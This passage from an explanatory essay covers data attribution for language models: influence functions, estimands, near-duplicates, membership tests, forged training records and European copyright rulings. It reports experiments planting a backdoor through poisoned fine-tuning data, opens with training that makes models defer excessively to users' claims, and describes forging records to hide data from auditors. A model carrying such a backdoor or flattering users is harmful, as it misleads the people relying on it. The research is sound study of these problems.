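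The two accounts are partly compatible, because one concerns where the excess weight came from and the other concerns how the model applies it. Training on approval might make a model give more weight to every claim in its prompt, or only to the user's claims. Researchers could distinguish these effects by testing the same model before and after such training, with identical claims from users and from other sources.

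Some evidence suggests that a model can discount opinions without discounting evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models worked examples in which the reasoning considered what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. On debate questions with firmly stated opinions, this reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02. They checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for stubbornness by adding explicit evidence for or against a claim, and its answers still responded to the evidence. They didn't test whether it would still accept a reliable source's claim without supporting evidence, which the models in the other study became less likely to do.

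## Which counterfactual defines the influence of a training example

Testing a model before and after a stage of training shows what the whole stage did, but not which training examples were responsible. A newspaper that wants payment for its articles needs to know the effect of particular examples, and so does a developer who wants to find the source of an unwanted behavior. Researchers call the task of estimating these effects data attribution.

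In principle, the counterfactual definition carries over easily. With a prompt, we delete the professor's sentence and run the model again. With training data, we delete an example and train the model again. The difference is the example's leave-one-out influence:

leave-one-out influence = behaviour after training on all the data − behaviour after training on all the data except this example

If a model trained on all the data gives out a leaked password with probability 0.9, and a model trained without one web page does so with probability 0.2, the page's influence is 0.7.

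The difficulty is that retraining a large model can take months, while rerunning a prompt takes seconds. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that scoring every example by retraining takes as many training runs as there are examples. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) add in *DATE-LM* that even the shortcut of retraining on random subsets takes hundreds of runs, which is feasible only for fairly small language models.

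### Estimating influence without retraining

The best-known way to avoid retraining is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It asks what would happen if training gave an example very slightly more weight, and answers with a formula. For a training example *z* and a query *q*,

influence(*z*, *q*) = −∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss on *z* would rise if that parameter increased. ∇L(*q*) is the same for the query. H, the Hessian, records how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's direct effect on the parameters into the shift that remains after the rest of the training data has counteracted it. The formula combines these into a single number (ᵀ turns the first gradient from a column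 into a row so that they can be multiplied). If the number is negative, more weight on *z* lowers the loss on *q*, so *z* helps the model predict *q*.

A model with one parameter always predicts the same number. If we train it on 2, 4 and 9, with half the squared error as the loss, the best prediction is the average, 5. Removing the 9 and retraining lowers the prediction by 2, to 3. For the influence function, the Hessian H is 1 and the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so extra weight on the 9 raises the prediction at a rate of 4. Removing one of three examples takes away a weight of 1/3, so the estimated change is −4/3. This estimate is poor, but it improves as the dataset grows. If we remove a 9 from 1,000 examples that average 5, retraining and the formula both give a change of about −0.004.

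The formula assumes that training has found a single best setting of the parameters, but developers usually stop training a neural network before it has fully settled, and many different settings may be about equally good. Researchers therefore replace H with an approximation they can always invert. H is also enormous, since a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compressed both the gradients and the approximation to H, which let them score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

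### Different methods answer different questions

Attribution methods often rank the same examples very differently, and researchers usually blame poor approximations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods often disagree because they answer different questions. They say that influence has no definite meaning until we specify three things:

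1. The behaviour: what we measure about the model, such as its loss on a text or its score for an answer.
2. The intervention: what we do to the example, such as removing it or giving it more weight.
3. The counterfactual training process: how we get from the changed data to a changed model, such as retraining from scratch or taking one more training step.

The influence is then the average change in the behaviour. These choices fix the estimand, the exact quantity a method is meant to estimate. Two methods with different estimands can give different results even when neither has any error.

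Leave-one-out influence removes the example, retrains the model and measures whatever behaviour we care about. An influence function measures the loss on the query after a tiny increase in the example's weight, assuming that the trained model then settles at a nearby optimum. Gradient similarity measures the loss on the query after one extra training step on the example, and trajectory-based methods add up such effects over several points in training. Some methods compare the model's internal representations of the example and the query. Li and colleagues show that this comparison is also equivalent to a counterfactual, in which one training step raises the model's output for the example regardless of its correct label.

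They used a simple classifier of clothing pictures to separate the two kinds of disagreement. The classifier has a single best setting, so they could calculate most of the quantities exactly. They ranked 1,000 training examples by their influence on each of 1,000 queries, then changed one part of the specification at a time. An agreement of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

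| Part changed | Rankings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, and the correct class's lead over all the others combined | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss, and the correct class's lead over its strongest rival | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss, and the correct class's raw score | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removing the example, and increasing its weight very slightly | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removing the example, and increasing its weight 10,000 times as much | 0.77 |
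| Training process | One training step, and five steps | 0.96 |
| Training process | One training step, and settling at a new optimum | 0.04 |

The first pair had to agree, because the loss always falls when the lead over all the other classes grows. A raw score is different, because it can rise without changing the prediction if the other classes' scores rise just as much. In the last pair, one extra step shows what the model learns from seeing the example again, while settling at a new optimum shows what remains of that change after the model has also refit the other examples. Someone who asks which pictures most influenced a prediction could get two almost unrelated lists, depending on which of these they meant.

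Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small neural network and found mostly the same pattern, except that removing an example and increasing its weight gave unrelated rankings. That exception deserves some caution because the two interventions agreed on whether an example helped or hurt in only 5% to 11% of cases, far less often than chance would produce. Perhaps the extra optimisation changed the network in much the same way under both interventions and outweighed the effect of the example.

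Approximation error also affects the rankings. In comparisons that kept the specification fixed, a formula's rankings generally agreed less with the exact ones as the training step or the change in weight grew. But such a comparison is a fair test only if the formula and the exact result have the same estimand.

### Finding the examples behind a language model's answers

The choice of behaviour also matters in language models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions with explanations. They gave 500 of the examples wrong answers and paired another 500 with explanations from other questions. They then tested how well several methods could find each group, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.1 for a random one.

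The methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the training examples with wrong answers when they measured influence on the model's score for an answer or on that answer's lead over its rivals, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured influence on the loss on the explanation. For the examples with misplaced explanations, gradient similarity did better with the loss on the explanation (0.60) than with the answer's lead (0.24). The model and the training data were the same throughout, so "the examples that influenced this response" could refer to either group, depending on which part of the response we mean.

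In a second experiment they planted a backdoor, using 500 poisoned training examples to teach the model to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The trained model did so on 81% of new questions with that phrase and context. The trajectory-based method TracIn scored 0.87 at finding the poisoned examples when the behaviour being traced was the model's score for the wrong answer. It scored 0.48 with the loss on the whole response, and 0.10, no better than chance, with the loss on the explanation.

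One experiment removed the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained the model to check whether those examples caused the backdoor. The table shows averages over three training runs. LESS is another gradient-based method.

| Examples removed | Poisoned examples among them | Wrong answers to triggered questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | About 50 | 81% |
| Top 500 by LESS, using the answer's lead | About 120 | 80% |
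| Top 500 by TracIn, using the answer's score | About 420 | 5.3% |
| All 500 poisoned examples | 500 | 5.0% |

This is good evidence that TracIn's top 500 caused the backdoor as a group, but it doesn't validate the score of any single example. In the second row, the training set lost about 120 poisoned examples and the backdoor worked as well as before, so the other 380 were evidently enough. Removing just one would presumably have changed nothing, so by the leave-one-out measure each poisoned example probably had almost no influence, although together they produced the backdoor.

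### Duplicates, groups and shares of credit

Exact copies are the simplest case. Suppose two web pages contain the same leaked password, and a model learns the password if its training data includes at least one of them. Either page is enough on its own, just as either the lightning or the match is enough to start the forest fire.

| Question | Page 1 | Page 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do we lose by removing it from the full data? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
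| What do we gain by adding it to data with neither page? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What is its Shapley value? | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first row shows leave-one-out influence, where the two pages' scores add up to 0 although the true effect of the pair is 1. In the second row, the scores add up to 2. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this overestimate, in which two near-duplicates each look highly influential, but adding both has about the same effect as adding one. Its method corrects for the overlap, and its estimates match the results of retraining without a group much better than those of earlier influence methods.

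The Shapley value comes from game theory, and *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training examples. An example's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it when we add the examples to an empty dataset one at a time, in random order. Here the first page we add gets all the credit, and each page is first half the time, so each gets 1/2. With *m* copies, each gets 1/*m*. Each copy's responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure is also 1/*m*, but the two measures can differ. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, whereas the responsibilities of the 17 winning votes in Halpern's election add up to more than 2.

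Sharing credit equally is not always fair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who copies a dataset would receive half its value. If nine websites republish an author's article, the author's share falls to a tenth. The paper proposes a version of Data Shapley that accounts for which data came from which. A court might well want such a rule, but it would then be choosing how to divide the credit, and retraining could not show that its choice was correct.

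To measure the effect of near-duplicates, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Most records were unique, but 100 came in five versions that differed by a single token. Including a unique record in training improved the model's prediction of that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for records with near-duplicates. Yet when they asked a model the question, its answer overlapped with the training text about five times as much for the records with near-duplicates. So measuring memorisation by a record's influence on itself would have ranked the better-memorised texts lower.

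The model still learned something from each additional near-duplicate of a record. All four of a record's other versions were missing from only about one in 16 training sets. If any one version had been as good as all five, including a particular version would have helped only in those sets, and its influence would have been about a sixteenth of a unique record's. The observed influence was about a third of a unique record's.

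Removing a whole group of examples avoids having to divide the credit among them. We retrain without the group and compare the new model with the original. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) applies this to artistic styles in image generators, where people often want to know about a whole style rather than single pictures. Retraining once for each group still takes a lot of compute, so *GUDA* starts from the original model and makes it unlearn the group. On a small set of images, this was about 100 times faster than retraining.

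The result depends on which texts we include in the group. If a newspaper asks what would happen without the articles on its own website, copies on other sites may hide most of their effect. If it asks what would happen without its articles anywhere, the group must include every copy, and somebody has to decide whether a close paraphrase counts as a copy.

### Chance in training

Training a model twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are partly random. Li and colleagues treat this randomness as noise by defining influence as an average over it. Meeus and colleagues do the same when they average over hundreds of models trained with and without a record.

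An average can hide a real effect, however. Suppose that with the example in the data, every training run produces a model that answers "yes" to a question half the time. Without it, half of the runs produce a model that always says "yes" and half produce one that never does. The example's average influence on the probability of "yes" is 0, although removing it would change how every model behaves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a newer approach, distributional data attribution, which would detect this difference because it estimates how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data.

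The right approach depends on who is asking. A developer choosing data for the next model needs to know an example's usual effect across training runs, and perhaps how much that effect varies. Someone harmed by a model already in use wants to know about the one training run that produced it. Answering that question requires repeating the run without the example but with the same random choices. This raises the same problem as with sampled answers, because deleting an example can shift the position of every later one. One solution is to leave the example in place but exclude it from the parameter updates.

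A single retraining can also mislead. When Li and colleagues used TracIn with the loss on the whole response, removing the top 500 examples lowered the rate of wrong answers to an average of 56% over three runs, with a spread of ±35 percentage points. Some of that spread arose because the method found many more of the poisoned examples in some runs than in others.

### When the model collects its own data

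So far we have assumed that the rest of the data stays the same when we remove an example. This assumption fails when a model learns from its own behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, if people reward an agreeable response early on, the model will write more agreeable responses, and people will then rate those.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two questions about such an event. We can hold the later data fixed and ask how the final model would differ if it hadn't learned from the event, which Rege calls replay. Or we can let the changed model go on to collect new data. The two are related by

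influence with new data = average influence under replay + effect of the change in which data the model collects

Suppose training can go well or badly after an early reward, and the final model scores 0.90 if it goes well and 0.50 if it goes badly. It goes well 70% of the time if the model learns from the reward and 40% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that the reward does slight damage either way, so that without it the scores would be 0.95 and 0.55. Under replay, which keeps the later data fixed, the reward is harmful because it lowers the score by 0.05. But if the later data can change, the reward is helpful because it raises the average score by 0.07, from 0.71 to 0.78.

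Rege proves that the sign can flip like this even for a learner that makes only two choices between two options. More replays don't solve the problem, because even if we knew how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data, we still wouldn't know how the event changed the chance of each sequence. We can work this out from ordinary training records if the model affects its data only through its own actions, if we know how it chooses them, and if the original model might also have taken the actions that the changed model would take. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed reward model seems to come close to meeting these conditions, but training on conversations with users doesn't, because users may change what they ask in response to the model. The gap between the two definitions is small when each update changes the model only slightly and the model never becomes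 almost certain of its choices.

### From training examples to internal components

Recent work traces training examples to parts of a model instead of its outputs. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that make "B" more likely after "A" if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The paper replaces the influence function's loss on a query with a measure of how well the head does this, and includes only the head's own parameters.

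They then retrained four small models, of 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when these heads form. Ignoring the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, while ignoring as many random examples made hardly any difference. Repeating the influential examples made the heads form sooner. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as XML code or the string "Aczg" over and over. But the heads eventually became about equally strong whether the researchers ignored or repeated the influential examples, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of all examples. The influential examples therefore affected when the heads formed more than whether they formed.

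In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) study a small Llama model's refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour without a known component. They predict refusal from 75 internal features and estimate how one training step on an example would change the weights in that prediction. Leaving out the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all the examples. However, the refusal prediction was right for only 69.6% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, and always guessing the more common response would have been right for 68.0%. The prediction is also a kind of probe, so a feature's weight in it doesn't show that the model acts on that feature when it refuses.

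Both methods define the use of a training example counterfactually, not mechanistically. In the terms of Li and colleagues, the behaviour being measured is internal, but the question is still how it would differ after a change in training. To show mechanistic use, a researcher would also have to show that the model's parameters store information from the example and that the model acted on this information when it produced the output. It isn't enough to show that an example strengthened a head and, separately, that the head affected an answer, because the answer might have been the same without the example, as with the boulder and the hiker.

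Studying the finished model also has limits. Patching might show that it retrieves the leaked password from a particular layer, but not which of the two web pages put it there. The usual form of TracIn can't distinguish the pages either, because it calculates each example's gradient at a few saved points in training, and identical texts have identical gradients at each point. A record of every update could distinguish them. If the model learned the password from the first page, it would have had little left to learn from the second, and the first page would be the cause in the same way that Suzy's rock was.

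## Whether having been trained on a text is the same as using it

A complete record of training would show which web page a model learned the password from, but a newspaper or songwriter who sues an AI company rarely has that record. They usually start with the simpler question of membership, which is whether the training data included their text at all.

Sometimes membership is all that matters. If a hospital trains a model only on records of patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that your record was in the data also learns that you have the disease. In other disputes, people draw one of two unreliable inferences: that the model uses a text because it was trained on it, or that it was trained on the text because it appears to use it.

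### Testing for membership

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced such tests for machine learning models in 2017. Their method relied on the fact that models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. They trained "shadow" models on data similar to the target model's. Since they knew which examples each shadow model was trained on, they could train another program to recognise training examples from the shadow models' outputs, then apply it to the target model.

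The simplest way to test whether a language model was trained on a text is to check whether its loss on the text is unusually low. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that hasn't seen them. A stronger test is to train some reference models with the text and others without it, then check which group the tested model resembles more.

These tests work poorly on large language models. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the tests barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because developers train a model on an enormous number of texts but only a few times on each. In 2025, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried the stronger kind of test on models with up to a billion parameters. It beat guessing, but in realistic conditions it scored below 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For many individual texts, the result varied so much between training runs that it was no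 better than guessing.

A weak test can miss a real effect, so these results don't show that the undetected texts had no influence. But a single training example often has very little influence. In the backdoor experiment described earlier, all 500 poisoned examples were in the training set, yet removing about 120 of them did not weaken the backdoor.

### Reciting a text that is not in the data

If a model can recite a long passage, it seems safe to conclude that the passage was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing passages and training again. They proceeded in four steps:

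1. Train a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. Give it the first 25 tokens of every document, and collect the cases in which it continues with exactly the next 25.
3. Delete all the collected 50-token passages from the training data.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what is left, and see which of the deleted passages it can still complete.

They did this with models of four sizes, from about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest completed 76,648 passages in the second step and the largest 175,813. When the researchers deleted only exact copies, the new models could still complete up to 40% of the passages.

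The researchers searched the original data for a random selection of the passages the new models produced and found near-duplicates of every one, which had escaped deletion because they differed slightly. These near-duplicates were backups in the sense used earlier. The exact copies were members of the first model's training data, and that model recited the passages, but it would probably have recited them without those copies. Membership and recitation together therefore don't establish that the output depended counterfactually on a particular copy.

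The results also challenge the usual definition of membership, which counts a text as a member of the training data if the two share at least one run of *n* tokens (an *n*-gram). Developers use similar rules to check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3.

No value of *n* works well. If *n* is 50, changing one word in a 50-token passage makes it a non-member. If *n* is 5, any text containing a common phrase such as "at the end of the" is likely to be a member. Liu and colleagues also tried the stricter kind of deletion, removing every stretch of the data that shared five consecutive tokens with a collected passage. The new models could still complete about 1% of the passages. Many of these passages followed an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman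 numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular text.

Membership tests have the same problem. Training on a near-copy also lowers the loss on the original, so a test that looks for low loss or successful completion tends to flag texts that closely resemble members. Duan and colleagues had already given the fuzzy boundary between members and non-members as a second reason the tests did badly. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on the claim being tested. If a blogger copied an article with two words changed and the model was trained on the copy, the article's author would say the test was right, while the developer could truthfully say that the article itself was never in the data.

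### Getting round the definition on purpose

A developer could exploit this gap. Liu and colleagues took three texts that were too new for the models to have seen, each about 1,000 characters long, including part of a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They created up to 2,000 altered versions of each text and used them to fine-tune Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters.

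They altered the texts in three ways:

- They cut the text into overlapping chunks and filled the remaining positions with random tokens.
- They replaced tokens at regular or random intervals with random ones.
- They changed letters between upper and lower case, as in "THIS Is A stRing". A model receives quite different tokens for such a string, even though a person reads the same words.

Cutting the text into chunks of 25 tokens mostly failed. Replacing tokens worked so well that even the smallest model could recite the original text after training on versions with about half the tokens replaced. Changing the case of letters also generally worked. Larger models did better, and some needed only a few training steps.

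The original text was not a member under the overlap definition, because no altered version shared a long enough run of tokens with it. But the model plainly used it under the counterfactual definition, because if the article had said something else, the altered versions would have been different and the model would have recited something else. Liu and colleagues fault the overlap definition because it covers only the finished dataset and not what went into preparing it. In this case, producing the 2,000 altered versions required having the article.

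So a non-member can have a large influence, at least when "member" means a text with a matching sequence in the data. A looser definition could count every text from which someone derived training data, but applying it would require the dataset's history as well as its contents.

### Why a membership test is not proof

A copyright owner needs evidence that will convince a judge that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test on ordinary data can provide it, because nobody can measure how often the test would wrongly indicate that a model was trained on a text.

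They first make the claim precise. Suppose a developer has collected a dataset that includes the text *x*, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove *x* before training. The owner wants to reject the hypothesis that the developer removed it. Let T be the result of the test, such as the loss on *x*, and let S be the set of results that would lead the owner to accuse the developer. Then

false positive rate = probability that T(*f*, *x*) is in S, for models *f* trained without *x*

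To measure this rate directly, we would have to train many models without *x* and run the test on each. Researchers can do this with small models. An outsider doesn't know what else was in a commercial model's training data or exactly how the company trained it, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

Researchers have therefore used a substitute. They keep the one model they have and try the test on other texts that they know were not in the data:

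substitute rate = probability that T(*f*, *x*′) is in S, for texts *x*′ known to be absent

The two rates can be very different. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, half of all models trained without *x* still have a low loss on it, while no model has a low loss on any of the comparison texts. The actual false positive rate is then 50%, but the substitute rate is 0.

The comparison texts also tend to differ from *x* in ways unrelated to membership. One common benchmark uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. A program could do well on it just by looking for dates. Das and colleagues found that methods that never use the model could beat published membership tests on such benchmarks.

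Researchers have tried to fix this by choosing comparison texts that more closely resemble the training texts. Zhang and colleagues agree that this helps, but say that the resulting tests have little power and apply to few texts.

Comparing a model's loss on a published article with its loss on an unpublished draft of the same article controls for author, subject and style, but not for the effects of publication. Other sites may quote the article, and a model that has trained only on those sites will also have a lower loss on the published wording than on the draft. A lower loss therefore doesn't show that the model trained on the article itself. The article did influence the model that trained only on the quotations, although it was never in that model's training data.

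The argument applies to proof from the test alone. In American and English civil cases, a claimant usually has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, and can add other evidence, such as the company's own records. But the court still needs some idea of the test's false positive rate to decide how much weight to give a positive result. If a test flags 30% of members, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 30 when the test also flags 1% of non-members, but doesn't change them when it flags 30% of non-members.

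### Three kinds of better evidence

Zhang and colleagues recommend three alternatives. The first is to plant a random string, known as a canary, in the text before publishing it. A newspaper could, for instance, add a random nine-digit number to each article. To test a model later, it would calculate the model's loss on every possible number, or on a large random sample of them, and see where the real one ranks. If the newspaper makes an accusation only when its number is among the *k* with the lowest loss, out of N possible numbers, then

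false positive rate ≤ *k* / N

Whatever model the company trained, at most *k* numbers can be in its top *k*. If the newspaper picked its number at random from N possible numbers, and the model is independent of that choice, the chance that its number is among them is at most *k*/N. With 1,000 possible numbers and *k* = 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. With all one billion nine-digit numbers, it is at most one in 100 million. The newspaper doesn't need to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from its own choice and not from the company's training.

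Because of the condition of independence, the canary shows only that a text carrying the number was in the training data, not where the company found it. If another site republished the article with its number and the company trained on that page, the model would recognise the number even if the company had never visited the newspaper's site. The canary also can't help with articles that the newspaper published before it started adding numbers.

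The second alternative is a watermark, which spreads the randomness through the data. The owner might replace some letters with identical-looking characters in a secret random pattern, then test whether the model assigns a higher probability to that pattern than to others the owner could have chosen. The same reasoning about false positives applies.

The third is extraction, which means getting the model to produce a substantial part of the text. The owner assumes that a model not trained on the text would have a negligible chance of reciting it. Of the three, only extraction works for texts already in circulation, and some copyright plaintiffs make this argument.

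Liu and colleagues' results weaken that assumption but probably don't refute it. The 50-token passages their models completed either followed a pattern or had near-duplicates in the training data. A model that recites several verses of a distinctive song almost certainly got the wording from its training data, because the verses don't follow a pattern. But that data may have contained only a near-copy, a set of excerpts or a deliberately scrambled version. Extraction is therefore strong evidence that the model learned the wording in training, but weaker evidence that the company used a particular document.

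All these methods detect membership only through its effects. If a text was in the data and left no trace in the model, no test of the model can reveal it, and the owner has to rely on the company's records.

### Forged training records

Thudi, Jia and colleagues also showed in 2022 how a company could construct a training record that leaves out an example it used, a technique called forging. Each training step calculates the average gradient over a small batch of examples and moves the model's parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If a batch without the example has nearly the same average gradient as the one the company used, it would have moved the parameters to nearly the same place, so the company could list it in the record instead.

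The model with one parameter from the previous section shows how this works. It always predicts the same number θ, and its gradient for an example *y* is θ − *y*. With a learning rate η, one training step is

new θ = θ − η × (θ − average of the batch)

Suppose the company trained on a batch containing 2 and 9, whose average is 5.5. If its data also include 4 and 7, it can record that it used those instead. Their average is also 5.5, so the training step is identical, and nobody can tell from the parameters that the model was trained on the 9.

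For a real network, the forger finds each step in the record whose batch included the unwanted example. For each one, they draw many alternative batches from the rest of the data and replace the original with the one whose update comes closest to the parameters the company actually reached. An inspector who repeats each step from the saved parameters has to allow for small discrepancies, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. If the forged steps fall within that tolerance, the record passes.

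Thudi and colleagues were concerned that a company asked to delete a person's data could leave its model unchanged and produce a forged record to claim that the model had never depended on that data. They concluded that an auditor can't verify deletion from the parameters and has to examine the procedure the company followed. In 2023, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri used forging to counter membership inference. When someone presents a test result as evidence that a model trained on their text, the developer can reply with a record in which the text doesn't appear. They called such a record a proof of repudiation.

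Later work suggests that convincing forgeries are much harder to make than this implies. The replacement batch has to match a single number if the model has one parameter, but a billion numbers at once if it has a billion. Baluta and colleagues (2023) derived conditions under which no other batch can lead to exactly the same parameters at a given step. Every saved step they sampled met these conditions, including steps the earlier method would have judged forgeable. They also found that small errors grow as training continues and produce noticeably different final models. Suliman and colleagues (2024) ran training on several kinds of hardware and reported that the errors in existing forgeries were orders of magnitude larger than the discrepancies that arise in honest training. An inspector with a strict enough tolerance should catch such forgeries.

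Both replies assume that the inspector has the saved parameters from before and after each step. Someone who has only the finished model can't make this check. They also can't determine what the developer used from the finished parameters alone, because many different histories might lead to nearly the same parameters.

Even a perfect forgery would show only that training could have produced the same model without the text. Membership depends on whether the model was in fact trained on it. Billy's ability to break the bottle doesn't show that Suzy never threw. The forger also chooses each replacement batch to match a training step that the real text helped produce, so the text determines what goes into the forged record even though it doesn't appear there. Liu and colleagues similarly used the article to prepare versions that didn't contain it.

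### A German court finds copies in the parameters

In November 2025, two courts ruled days apart on whether a trained model can itself be a copy under copyright law, and they reached opposite conclusions.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich regional court (LG München I) held that a model's memorisation of lyrics is a reproduction under German copyright law. It reasoned that the parameters fix the work in a physical form and that people can perceive it indirectly by prompting the model. According to the summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court considered it irrelevant that the parameters hold the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text.

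To decide whether the model had memorised a song, the court compared the original lyrics with what the model produced in response to a simple prompt. As PwC's *LG München* explains, the lyrics were in the training data, and the court ruled out chance because they were too long and complex. Zhang and colleagues defend this kind of extraction argument. The output is also better evidence than a successful probe, because the model produced it through its own computation. The prompt's simplicity matters because if the user had pasted in most of a verse, some of the information in the output would have come from the prompt.

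German law, following an EU directive, permits people to copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court applied this exception to the copies made while assembling the training data, but not to the training of the model itself. The court reasoned that memorised lyrics don't serve analysis and that they interfere with the songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. Under this ruling, a text's membership in the training data may be lawful even if the model's memorisation of it is not.

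Some researchers use "memorised" differently from the court. Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, say that a model has memorised a text if the right prompts can make it generate a very close copy. They don't mean that the model "contains" its training data in the sense that anyone could retrieve any given item. The Munich court didn't need that stronger claim, since it dealt only with lyrics that the model had reproduced. But it had to decide that being able to generate a text on request amounts to holding a copy of it, a legal judgement that no experiment could settle.

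### An English court finds no copy

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that the training data included some of Getty's images, but Getty still dropped two of its claims. According to the law blog TechnoLlama, Getty dropped the claim about copying during training because the training had taken place outside the UK, and the claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

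The remaining claim was for secondary infringement. English law forbids people to import or distribute an article that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the model was such a copy because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures. The judge agreed that something intangible, such as a set of parameters, can be an article. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion isn't one because it has never stored or reproduced any of the protected pictures.

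In Getty Images v Stability AI, the judge accepted expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns and doesn't keep the pictures. One expert noted that the dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the parameters 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. The model is therefore too small to store all the images, but it could still store some. The experts agreed that image models can memorise particular pictures, especially ones that appear many times in the data. But Getty didn't allege that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its works, and maintained that its case didn't depend on this.

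TechnoLlama, which welcomed the ruling, concludes that an owner must show that a model memorised their particular work. That seems right, and it means the two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had reproduced almost intact, while the London court had no evidence of any memorised picture. A judge could consistently hold that the first model contained copies and the second did not. Still, the London judge described the parameters as purely the product of learned patterns, and it is unclear whether she would have counted such patterns as a stored copy if they were detailed enough to regenerate a picture.

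### The Suno case and the appeals

The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) prohibited Suno from reproducing the songs, including for training in the United States, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by circumventing its download restrictions, and that the American fair use doctrine didn't excuse this. The court again found copies in the model, and compared the parameters to a JPEG or an MP3, which also discard some of the original data.

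The table shows how the three judgments treat each stage.

| Stage | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI | GEMA v Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying works for training | Data-mining exception covers assembling the dataset | Not decided, because Getty dropped the claim | Infringement |
| The trained model | Contains copies of the lyrics | Not an infringing copy | Contains copies of the songs |
| Outputs that reproduce the works | Infringement | Not decided, because Getty dropped the claim | Infringement |

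The first row concerns membership. The second resembles the first half of the mechanistic definition, that the model encodes the information. The courts that found copies inferred this from outputs without examining the parameters. The third concerns what the model produces, so a claimant doesn't have to establish where the text was stored. Copyright claims in Europe may come to rest mainly on outputs. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini model infringe copyright.

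None of the three judgments is necessarily final. The OpenAI case is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Förster (2026) notes that only some German legal scholars have endorsed the view that a model can contain a reproduction. When The Freelance reported on the Suno judgment in September 2026, the deadline for an appeal hadn't yet passed. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a ruling of 16 December, the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a novel point of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue the appeal in 2026.

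The findings of copying in these cases didn't depend on what the model would have produced if the company had left out the copies it took. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so the leave-one-out influence of each copy might be close to zero. That would hardly help a defendant whose model reproduces the lyrics, because all the copies were of the same protected work.

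## Which definition each oversight claim needs

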